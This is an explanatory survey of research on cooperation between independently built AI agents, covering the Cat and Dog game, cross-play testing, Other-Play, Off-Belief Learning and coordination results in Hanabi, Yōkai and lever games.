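# Cooperation between AI agents that share no common representation of each other

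## What agents built apart do and do not share

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A team that builds several agents can train them together, give them a shared vocabulary and correct their misunderstandings before release. Agents from separate developers get none of this preparation, and they increasingly encounter each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites coding software in which models from different providers write programs together, and the driverless cars of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to coordinate on the same roads. Researchers study the minimum that such agents must be able to rely on in each other to cooperate, drawing on game theory, machine learning, logic and the philosophy of language.

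### Cat and Dog

Two competent agents with the same goal can still fail to reach it because they interpret the same signal differently. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, isolates this failure in a small game called Cat and Dog. Alice and Bob stand on either side of a wall. A cat or a dog, chosen at random, is on Alice's side, and only she can see it. Alice moves once, then Bob moves once, and they share every reward.

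| Player | Move | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game before Bob moves | +1 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Bob | Guess the animal correctly | +10 |
| Bob | Guess the animal wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | +0.5 |

The best possible result is 10, from a right guess after a signal with no penalty. Two codes achieve this: light on for cat and off for dog, or the reverse. The rules give no reason to prefer either. Removing the wall secures 5 (10 for a right guess, minus the 5 deducted for removing it) and needs no code.

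Hayler and colleagues gave the game to language models, which read the rules in English and replied with a move. In one round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code, then chose "on" for cat. It also considered the wall, but gave up a certain 5 for a chance of 10. GPT-5.2 considered "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed dog, so the pair lost 10.

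Suppose that Bob always guesses, and let *p* be the probability that he reads the signal as Alice means it. The light is then worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, which beats the wall only if *p* is above three quarters. If the two codes are equally good and Alice knows nothing about Bob, *p* is one half and the light is worth 0 on average. A cautious Bob would decline to guess and collect 0.5, which is still less than the 1 Alice can get by ending the game herself. Either way, the light is the worst of her three options.

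### Policies, conventions and common ground

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, after every history it may have observed. Bob's policy in Cat and Dog needs only one entry for the light on, one for the light off, and one for each animal he might see once the wall is gone. Bob is Alice's partner, meaning the other agent in the interaction, whose design she did not choose.

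The two light codes are conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both agents use it, like driving on the left or on the right. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving or by slowing down. Robots that train together settle on swerving left or right at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet.

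Such robots do well in self-play, where an agent is paired with a copy of itself or with its training partner, but badly in cross-play, where independently produced agents play together for the first time. Hu and colleagues showed this gap in Cat and Dog by training ten pairs separately and then matching every Alice with every Bob. About half of the combinations scored +10 and the others −10. The average was near zero, less than Alice could have got by ending the game, even though every agent played perfectly with its own training partner.

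The mismatched pairs lacked common ground, which is whatever both agents can rely on both having, such as goals, observations, rules, terms or evidence. Alice and Bob both have the rules, the joint reward and the ability to tell a cat from a dog, and removing the wall requires nothing more. Using the light to communicate also requires a shared code. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. A player who is told that a card is green knows that it is green, whoever gives the hint. The player can conclude that the card is also safe to play only if both players have adopted a convention of hinting at playable cards.

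### Three kinds of difference

Hu's ten pairs came from the same program and differed only because of chance variation in training, so agents can miscoordinate even when they share a design. Agents from different developers differ in more ways, and are heterogeneous if they differ in architecture, ontology or description language.

Architecture is the way an agent is built and chooses its actions. Hayler and colleagues compared text agents, which receive a description of the situation each turn and reply with one move, with code agents, which read the rules once and write a program covering both players' moves. The same language model can serve as either. Anyone can read a code agent's policy in its program, but a text agent's policy is only implicit in its replies, so the experimenters had to estimate it by giving the model the same situation 100 times and counting the replies. Architecture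 therefore matters a good deal for what a partner can inspect, even when two agents would behave identically.

An ontology is the set of concepts, and relations among them, that an agent uses to describe its world. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes partly because they make it easy to illustrate differences in ontology. In its experiments, two language models each receive a maze map with about half the cells hidden and have to agree on a route by talking. One agent might describe the maze as a grid of cells, each with a row and a column, while another might describe it as corridors and corners. Neither description is more correct, but their terms do not correspond one to one, because a corridor takes in several cells and a cell can lie on two corridors.

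A description language is the formal or natural language in which an agent encodes hypotheses, programs or messages. Agents with identical concepts can still use different description languages. In one of the transcripts from Davidson and colleagues, both agents described the maze by coordinates, but the first wrote (row, column) and the second read (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in both conventions, so they did not reveal the mismatch, but (1,2) and (2,1) were swapped. Both agents ran on the same model, xAI's grok-3, so a shared architecture does not guarantee a shared notation.

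### What it means to lack a common representation

Two agents lack a common representation of each other when neither can write down the other's policy in its own terms and know that the description is right. An agent may be unable to write the description at all, or it may write one without knowing whether it is right.

Treutlein and colleagues consider two agents that face the same problem under different labels. A relabelling *f* matches each player, state, action and observation in one agent's version of the problem with exactly one in the other's, and it must leave the problem's probabilities and rewards unchanged. For rewards, this means *R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*′(*f*(*s*), *f*(*a*)), so taking action *a* in state *s* gives the same reward as taking the matching action in the matching state. Given *f*, an agent can translate a policy by playing *f*(*a*) wherever the original plays *a*. But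 more than one relabelling may meet these conditions. In Cat and Dog, swapping "on" and "off" changes no probability or reward. If Alice's policy is "signal X for cat" in her private labels, Bob can translate it in two ways that fit the rules equally well but lead to opposite guesses.

This is the easier case, because a complete matching exists and the only problem is choosing one. If one agent's ontology consists of cells and the other's consists of corridors, there may be no one-to-one matching.

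Knowing that a description is right is harder still. Observation covers only the histories that have occurred, out of a great many possible ones. An agent with four possible actions and three possible observations at each step can have any of 12<sup>10</sup> histories after ten steps, or about 62 billion. Two policies may agree on everything a partner has seen and differ at the next move. Even the few entries in Cat and Dog were unstable. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light" without changing any payoffs, some models changed how often they chose each move. Having the partner's source code does not settle the matter either. An agent could run the code to see what the partner does, but two agents that each simulate the other fall into an infinite regress, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

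But cooperation may require far less than a full description. If Alice removes the wall, she relies only on the small part of Bob's policy that determines what he does when he can see the animal, and she can predict that from the goal they share.

### Shared goals and partly conflicting goals

Because Alice and Bob receive the same reward, neither has a motive to mislead or doubt the other. If Bob learned Alice's code, he would use it. Their only difficulty is missing information, and the remedies are clearer signals, better inference about the partner, and actions that still work when one agent misreads the other.

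Agents need a different approach when their goals partly conflict. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considers two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. A programmer's payoff is *a* if both open their disks, *d* if both refuse, *c* for refusing while the other opens, and *b* for opening alone. If *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each programmer does better by refusing, whatever the other does, since *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. But if both refuse, each gets *d* when they could have had *a*.

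Here, even a perfect description of the partner's policy can be useless for cooperation. If the partner is certain to open the disk, the agent does better by refusing. That changes if the partner's cooperation depends on the agent's own in a way the agent can check, so the remedies are commitment and verification. Messages are also much less useful, because the sender may gain by deceiving.

In many real cases, agents share some interests but not others. Two players may both want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it, a complication that Treutlein and colleagues note and set aside. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes football players who all want the team to win, but whose contracts reward some for goals and others for assists. Better information will show such agents their options, but they will still have to settle whose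 preference gives way.

### A short history

Researchers have approached the problem in several ways since the 1980s, differing mainly in where they expect the common ground to come from.

The earliest large programme to try to set common standards for agents was the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched around 1990 to let intelligent systems exchange knowledge. According to Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, the project concluded that agents need languages at three levels: a syntax for writing knowledge down, an ontology to fix what the terms mean, and a communication language in which agents ask, inform and negotiate. The project produced a message format and protocol for this communication, which Finin, Fritzson and colleagues describe in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*. A standards body, the Foundation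 for Intelligent Physical Agents, began issuing its own specifications in 1996.

Game theorists have studied games in which players can read each other's programs. In the 1980s Ken Binmore analysed games between machines that first exchange numerical encodings of themselves. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if and only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Tennenholtz later generalised the idea as program equilibrium, a pair of programs that read each other's code before acting, where neither player gains by submitting a different program. His setting assumes an agreed programming language. This matters for the copy-checking program because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, it does not cooperate with an agent that does exactly the same thing but is formatted differently or written in another language. Barasz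 and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with proofs about behaviour, which can succeed even when the programs are written in different languages.

In robotics, ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent to work with unknown partners that the designer does not control. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, compare it to an accident in a foreign park, where strangers rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers all want the same thing, but they have no common language and don't know who has a phone or first-aid training. Stone and colleagues warned that partners in ad hoc teams may lack common models of the world as well as common protocols.

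Zero-shot coordination, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, lets developers agree on slightly more beforehand. They cannot agree on a policy for any particular game, but they can agree on a general learning rule. Each then trains an agent alone, and the agents have to coordinate the first time they meet. Mirsky and colleagues class this as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical. The 2020 paper puts more weight on a difference between the two settings. Partners in zero-shot coordination have themselves been prepared to meet strangers, whereas an ad hoc team may contain anyone.

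With language models, agents from different developers can now usually talk to each other in English, which none of the earlier approaches could rely on. Developers have also returned to standard protocols, such as Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A. Davidson and colleagues doubt that these protocols are enough, because nobody can write one in advance for every situation or enforce one on agents that belong to someone else. Their results suggest that a common natural language is not enough either. They tested 32 models on mazes, and nearly all did worse when solving a maze with a copy of themselves than when solving it alone with the same information.

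This leaves several problems, whose solutions together determine how much common ground cooperation needs. Developers need a test that exposes miscoordination before their agents meet in real use. An agent needs a way to choose its actions when no convention exists, and language-model agents fail at this for reasons of their own. Given time to interact, an agent can try to infer what an unknown partner is like from its behaviour, and to learn what the partner's messages mean through trial and feedback. Developers can also supply a vocabulary beforehand, through ontologies and protocols. Where they have not, they need to establish when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, and whether two models can exchange internal numerical states instead of words. When goals conflict, an agent also needs a way to prove from a partner's code that it will cooperate, or to verify a partner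 whose code nobody can read.

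## Testing whether agents built apart can cooperate

Agents that score perfectly in self-play can still fail with unfamiliar partners, as they did in Cat and Dog. To find such failures before release, researchers pair agents that were not trained together and record the scores in a table called a cross-play matrix.

### The cross-play matrix

The tester does not need to know how the agents work, only to have an environment in which all of them can act. The test has five steps:

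1. Collect agents from independent sources, such as separate training runs or separate developers. Language models do not train afresh for each game, so Hayler and colleagues count each program that a model writes as the equivalent of one training run.
2. Measure each agent alone, if the task has a one-player version, to check that it is competent.
3. Measure each agent in self-play.
4. Pair each agent with every other agent in both role orders, for enough games to average out luck.
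5. Enter the average scores in a matrix, with a row for each agent in the first role and a column for each agent in the second. Compare the diagonal, which holds the self-play scores, with the other cells.

Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average total reward when agent *i* takes the first role and agent *j* takes the second. Their cross-play score is the mean over the two role orders:

XP(*i*, *j*) = ½ [*J*(*i*, *j*) + *J*(*j*, *i*)]

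The self-play minus cross-play gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells. For *n* agents:

gap = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *J*(*i*, *i*) − (1/[*n*(*n* − 1)]) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> XP(*i*, *j*)

A large gap suggests that the agents rely on conventions that strangers do not share. However, the gap can also be small when agents do not cooperate well. If every agent playing Alice ended Cat and Dog immediately, all pairings would score 1 and the gap would be zero.

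### Three agents in Cat and Dog

As an example, suppose there are three agents that can each play Alice or Bob. Agent A uses the code "light on means cat", and agent B uses "light on means dog". Agent R removes the wall when it plays Alice, and declines to guess after a light signal when it plays Bob. All three name the animal correctly if they can see it.

| | A as Bob | B as Bob | R as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
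| **A as Alice** | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| **B as Alice** | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| **R as Alice** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A and B misread each other whichever one plays Alice, so XP(A, B) = −10. When A plays Alice with R, R declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. When R plays Alice, A sees the animal and the pair gets 5. XP(A, R) is the average of the two scores, 2.75, and XP(B, R) is the same.

The mean self-play score is (10 + 10 + 5)/3, or about 8.3. The mean cross-play score is (−10 + 2.75 + 2.75)/3, or −1.5, so the gap is about 9.8 points. R has the lowest self-play score of the three agents but the only positive cross-play average, 2.75, compared with about −3.6 each for A and B.

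### Reading the scores

The mean cross-play score of −1.5 is not close to the score of any of the three pairs. A mean is also uninformative when agents fall into groups. In *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), some agents coordinated almost perfectly within their own cluster but scored close to zero outside it. A developer of driverless cars would need to know about the worst pairs, so the full matrix of scores is more useful than its mean. When Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination, they also reported mean cross-play with the worst agent removed. This helps show whether one agent is responsible for a low score, but it leaves out a partner that the others might meet.

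A test can also miss a problem because it includes too few training runs. Researchers usually train their agents by running one program with different seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Suppose each run in Cat and Dog is equally likely to produce either of the two light codes. Two runs will then produce the same code half the time, and the test will show no gap. With eight runs, the chance that all of them produce the same code falls to 1 in 128.

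Even eight runs provide less evidence than the matrix's 56 off-diagonal cells suggest, because each agent appears in 14 of those cells and only four pairs can be formed without using an agent twice. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that researchers commonly calculate the margin of error as if all the cells were independent. The average is still unbiased, but the stated margin is unreliable. Their alternative uses each agent in only one pairing and divides the standard deviation of the *m* resulting scores by √*m*. This requires many training runs, and they kept the usual formula for their own main Hanabi results, partly because a single run took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 100 with five.

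Low cross-play scores can result from a lack of skill as well as from clashing conventions. Overcooked is a popular test game in which players prepare meals together. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that failures between strangers in Overcooked were largely due to poor state coverage, meaning the agents had not experienced enough of the possible situations in training. A new partner can lead such an agent into a situation it never learned to handle. Self-play will not expose this weakness, because a familiar partner keeps the agent in familiar situations. Researchers can check for it by starting the agent and its usual partner from the positions in which the mixed pair failed. If they fail there too, the problem is probably a lack of skill, since the two share conventions. Gessler and colleagues also built a new version of the game, with hidden information and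 chance events, in which full coverage is not enough to coordinate well.

### Changing the code but keeping the algorithm

Agents that differ only in their random seeds are a poor substitute for agents from different developers, because two companies that agree on a learning algorithm will still write their own code for it. A fair test would have several teams implement the same algorithm independently. Because this is expensive, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the code themselves.

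One study examined Other-Play, an algorithm that discourages agents from adopting arbitrary conventions, in a cooperative card game called Yōkai. The players have to sort face-down cards into groups by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one, and reveals or places a hint. A player can end the game early for a higher score, but the team loses if the cards are not yet sorted.

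Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 implementations and trained each with eight seeds, which gave 176 policies. The implementations differed in features such as the type of neural network, the number of layers, the starting weights, and how the learning rate changed during training. The researchers discarded eleven implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, to avoid mistaking incompetence for miscoordination. Among the other eleven, the mean cross-play score was 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) for agents from the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) for agents from different ones.

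So these differences in code did little or no harm beyond what changing the seed does. That supports the usual practice of testing with seeds alone, at least for this algorithm and this game. It does not show that the agents did as well with strangers as with their own partners, because every implementation the researchers kept had averaged at least 5 in self-play. The experiment also held much constant. One team wrote all the variants, so nobody had to interpret another team's description of the algorithm, and every agent trained on the same game with the same description of its cards and moves.

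Another detail of the code, the entropy coefficient, can have a large effect. It sets how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel and colleagues varied it in ordinary self-play training, without Other-Play. In four-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10 and lowered the self-play score from 24.59 to 24.34. A developer who looked only at self-play would have chosen the lower coefficient and produced agents that scored almost nothing with unfamiliar partners.

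Results also depend on the game. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) introduced Yōkai as a test because the best agents had almost reached the maximum cross-play score in Hanabi. In Yōkai, the leading methods still showed clear gaps between self-play and cross-play, and the methods that did best in Hanabi were not the best.

Agents from different developers may model the same game differently. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers, whose sensors and models of a disaster zone differ slightly. In one of the paper's test games, two agents choose among three levers. They earn the lever's reward if they pull the same one and lose 2 otherwise, but each agent sees the rewards with its own random errors. Agents trained by self-play generally did badly with other partners.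 Training for a known level of error helped when both agents had that level. When the levels differed, the pair did only as well as if both agents had the less accurate view.

Training across many levels of error largely solved this in games with several rounds, where an agent can watch and follow a better-informed partner. But it helped little when only one of the two agents had trained this way. The agents disagreed about what the levers were worth, but they all described the game in terms of the same three levers, so the experiment did not test agents with different ontologies.

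### Partners from different algorithms

Outside the laboratory, developers may not have agreed on an algorithm. Lucas and Allen (*Any-Play*, 2022) therefore distinguish intra-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of one algorithm, from inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from different algorithms. They gathered 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every pairing play 2,500 games, for a total of almost 41 million. Many of the agents used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play training method.

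| Training method | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD with an added prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| The same, with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents not to depend on private codes, had the best result when its agents were paired with others trained by the same algorithm and the worst when they were paired with agents trained by different ones. Lucas and Allen suggest that its agents succeed with each other because they all learn the same policy. Nothing in the other algorithms steers agents toward that policy, and Off-Belief Learning does not prepare its agents for partners that play differently.

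Any-Play, the paper's own method, trains two agents together. At the start of each game, the first agent receives a random number and has to play in a style that reveals it. The second has to recognise the style and cooperate with it, so it learns to work with many ways of playing. This second agent is the one later paired with unfamiliar partners. Any-Play had the best score when agents were paired with those trained by other algorithms, though it led the same agents trained without it by only about one point.

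Such scores depend heavily on which partners are in the pool. If A's developer adds two more agents with A's light code to the Cat and Dog test, A earns 10 with each of them, and its average cross-play score rises from about −3.6 to about 3.2. R still averages 2.75, so A overtakes R even though A itself hasn't changed. The Hanabi pool had a similar imbalance. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen obtained from earlier projects, 74 used SAD, which Off-Belief Learning does not use.

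Many of the agents Lucas and Allen tested were designed to cooperate with strangers, which could have biased the results. To try to correct for this, they also scored these agents with partners drawn only from three algorithms that lacked this aim. Any-Play again did best, but scored only 7.4 out of 25 points. Off-Belief Learning scored 1.0.

### Human-like partners kept out of reach

Lucas and Allen hoped that an agent's scores with partners trained by other algorithms would predict how well it works with people, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledged that they had not tested Any-Play with human players. Human trials are slow, costly and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers a substitute in which every candidate plays Hanabi with the same artificial partners that imitate people.

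They trained these partners, called human proxies, on more than 147,000 games from the website hanab.live. The proxies first learned to copy the players' moves, but with copying alone they often failed in situations that the recorded games did not cover. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting from the human style. With three players, this cut the share of self-play games that scored zero from about 71% to 0.27%.

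Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server so that developers can't train agents to suit them. They release only 3,079 of the human games. Developers have to register an evaluation in advance and then get a single run of 1,000 games.

Off-Belief Learning did very badly in Lucas and Allen's pool but came first in the initial two-player results, with a mean of 21.04, although it had used no human data. How well an agent cooperates with strangers therefore depends on who the strangers are, and a single pool of partners cannot measure it.

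These results also show that a mean over many games can hide large differences between them. Other-Play had a mean of 13.91 but a median of 19. At least half of its games scored 19 or more, so the rest must have averaged less than 9. Hanabi gives a team zero after its third mistake, and a mixture of good games and zeros would produce this pattern.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 played 100 games with the two-player proxies and averaged 5.43. Its average rose to 9.91 when the researchers described the players' conventions in its instructions, but its median was zero in both cases. The descriptions were evidently not enough for the model to use the conventions reliably.

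The proxies also have limits. They predicted a human player's exact move about 63% of the time in two-player games and 43% to 44% in three-player games, though several moves are often reasonable. All the recorded players used a family of strategies called the H-Group conventions, so a high score mainly shows that an agent can cooperate with players who use those conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tried the proxies with live human partners, a test they describe as the ultimate validation.

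## Choosing actions without an agreed convention

Developers who cannot test their agents together can still agree on a general learning rule for zero-shot coordination. Each agent then learns separately by reinforcement learning, playing a game many times and adjusting its policy to raise its average reward. Ordinary self-play is a poor rule for this purpose because it rewards arbitrary conventions. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, two of the rules from the cross-play tests, avoid such conventions in different ways.

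### Symmetries and Other-Play

Other-Play makes use of the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling that turns a game into itself. If φ is the relabelling, then for every state *s*, action *a*, next state *s*′ and observation *o*:

- *P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)
- *R*(φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *R*(*s*, *a*)
- *O*(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*)

Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a goal in the middle. Flipping the room from top to bottom makes no difference as long as "up" and "down" also change places. In Hanabi, each of the 120 permutations of the five card colours is a symmetry.

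Applying φ to a policy π gives the relabelled policy φ(π), which plays φ(*a*) wherever π plays *a*. As in the cross-play matrix, *J*(π<sup>1</sup>, π<sup>2</sup>) is the average total reward when the first player follows π<sup>1</sup> and the second follows π<sup>2</sup>. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*. Other-Play maximises a different quantity:

*J*<sub>OP</sub>(π) = E<sub>φ</sub> [ *J*(π<sup>1</sup>, φ(π<sup>2</sup>)) ]

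Here E<sub>φ</sub> is the average over all the symmetries, weighted equally. The agent therefore trains with a partner that uses a randomly relabelled version of its own policy, so it gains nothing from a code that the relabelling scrambles.

In Cat and Dog, swapping "on" and "off" is a symmetry. A pair that uses a light code scores 10 when the relabelling preserves the code and −10 when it reverses it, for an average of 0. Removing the wall scores 5 under every relabelling, so Other-Play leads the pair to remove it.

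A developer can add Other-Play to any self-play algorithm by randomly relabelling what each agent sees at the start of each training game. Each agent gets its own relabelling, so in Hanabi one player might see certain cards as red while the other sees them as blue.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers, without communicating. They score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1.0, they can do no better than choose at random, which scores 0.1 on average.

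Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1.0. The nine better levers are interchangeable, so the symmetries are all the permutations of those nine, and the 0.9 lever stays fixed. If the agent picks a 1.0 lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so their expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. If the agent picks the 0.9 lever, so does its partner, and they score 0.9.

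Mixing the two choices does not help. If both players pull the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise aim for a 1.0 lever, the Other-Play value is

*J*<sub>OP</sub> = 0.9*q*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>/9

which is highest at *q* = 1. Self-play leads to the opposite result. A pair that trains together can earn 1.0 by settling on any of the nine better levers, so it never learns to pull the only one on which separately trained agents can reliably meet.

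The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner's developer has used the same rule. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to work with a population of self-play agents would choose among the 1.0 levers at random, since none of its partners would pull the 0.9 lever. The two developers must be working with the same game and the same symmetries, and both must have decided to use Other-Play.

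In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, while their self-play score stayed at about 24. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07.

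Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the 20 decks that both agents played, the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 and lower on 3. The trial was small and used only one agent of each kind, but it suggests that avoiding arbitrary choices between colours also helps agents cooperate with people.

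Other-Play does not prevent every private convention. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Permuting the colours leaves this convention intact, because a hint of any colour means the same thing, but an unfamiliar partner would not understand it.

### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning prevents agents from inventing such meanings, by having them make different assumptions about the past and the future. An agent interprets every past action as if a fixed policy π<sub>0</sub> had produced it, usually one that chooses moves at random. It expects every future action to come from π<sub>1</sub>, the competent policy that it is learning. After observing a history *h*, it values an action *a* as

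*Q*(*a* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *h*, π<sub>0</sub>) · *V*(*s*, *a*, π<sub>1</sub>)

where *P*(*s* | *h*, π<sub>0</sub>) is the probability that the hidden situation is *s* if everyone has played π<sub>0</sub> so far, and *V*(*s*, *a*, π<sub>1</sub>) is the average reward from taking *a* there if everyone then plays π<sub>1</sub>.

Cat and Dog shows how this works. Alice has four possible moves, counting "on" and "off" separately, and a random Alice makes each a quarter of the time, whichever animal she sees. If Bob sees the light on, the probability that there is a cat is

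*P*(cat | on) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½

Bob has learned nothing from the light. A guess is worth 0 on average and declining is worth 0.5, so he declines. If Alice has removed the wall, even at random, he can see the animal, so he names it and earns 10.

Alice expects Bob to play this way, so the light is worth 0.5 to her and ending the game is worth 1. Removing the wall is worth more, −5 + 10 = 5, so she removes it.

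This result depends on Alice expecting Bob to be competent. If she had instead trained only to do well with a random partner, she would expect Bob to pick one of his three moves at random even when he could see the animal, for an average reward of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17. The wall would then be worth about −4.8, so she would end the game. In their 2021 paper on Off-Belief Learning, Hu and colleagues found this behaviour in agents trained to respond to a random partner.

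They also proved that a given starting policy leads to only one trained policy, once the developers have fixed how much randomness to allow between actions of similar value. The starting policy determines what the last player believes, and these beliefs determine the last move. The last move determines the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start of the game. Training therefore never has to settle on one of several conventions, and nobody has to supply a list of symmetries.

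A policy trained with a random π<sub>0</sub> relies only on grounded information, the facts that the game itself reveals. The researchers then repeated the process, using the first trained policy as the new π<sub>0</sub>. Agents at this second level assume that a hint comes from a partner who shares useful facts, so they can infer more from it than from a random partner's hint. Hu and colleagues compared four such levels with Other-Play in two-player Hanabi, and also paired all the agents with one trained to copy human players.

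| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents, which use no conventions, score almost 21 points in Hanabi, and almost as many with partners they haven't trained with. The later levels recover most of the remaining points, and their self-play and cross-play scores stay close because every developer's agents learn the same inferences in the same order.

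Hanabi suits Off-Belief Learning because the rules require even a random player's hints to be true. In Yōkai, as Ruhdorfer and colleagues explain, players can put a hint on a card whose colour does not appear on the hint. A hint placed at random therefore gives no information about the card beneath it, so a level 1 agent has little information to use. Off-Belief Learning was among the leading methods that still had a gap between self-play and cross-play in Yōkai.

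### Several equally good policies

Treutlein and colleagues showed that Other-Play's objective can have more than one best policy. Hu and colleagues had assumed there was only one when they argued that Other-Play is the best possible rule. Treutlein and colleagues formalised the setting as a label-free coordination game, in which each developer receives the same problem with its labels randomly shuffled, trains a full team on that version, and submits one member. The submitted agents then play the original problem together.

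Their counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. Players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled. In the first round they can only choose at random, so they match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round in two ways. Both can repeat the lever they just pulled, or both can switch to the other one.

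Each policy averages 0 points in the first round. In the second, it earns 1 point after a match and averages 0 after a mismatch, because the players then choose at random again. Both policies therefore average ½ point in total and are equally good under Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, so their average total is −½. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with Other-Play, some runs produced one policy and some produced the other.

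Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a score that does not depend on labels. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play and submits the one with the highest score. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with fixed random weights. It took game histories as input, in a standard form that recorded only whether each action was new or repeated an earlier one, and produced a number for each history. Choosing from up to 32 policies in this way brought cross-play scores close to the best possible. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game.

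They still consider this answer unsatisfactory. Developers who agree on a network's random weights have agreed on an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without one. One reply is that some tie-breakers are less arbitrary than others. For example, developers who prefer simpler policies might all choose repeating over switching without discussing it.

That reply fails when none of the tied policies is sensible. In another of their games, the players have slightly different tasks in the final round, which is enough to distinguish one player from the other. If they fail to match in an earlier round, every optimal policy under Other-Play has one particular player switch levers while the other stays. The game gives no reason to pick one player over the other for this, and a more natural policy would have both choose at random again. That policy scores lower under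 the Other-Play objective, so a tie-breaker cannot select it.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that developers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. For language models, the shared idea can be a set of written principles, which Hayler and colleagues call coordination-friendly definitions.

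### Finding the symmetries

Other-Play also requires a list of symmetries, which may be hard to compile. In Yōkai, cards have positions as well as colours, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues considered it impractical to list every symmetry. They gave the agents two families of symmetries, permutations of the colours and rotations of the grid. Two developers who both used Other-Play but chose different families would be training for different objectives.

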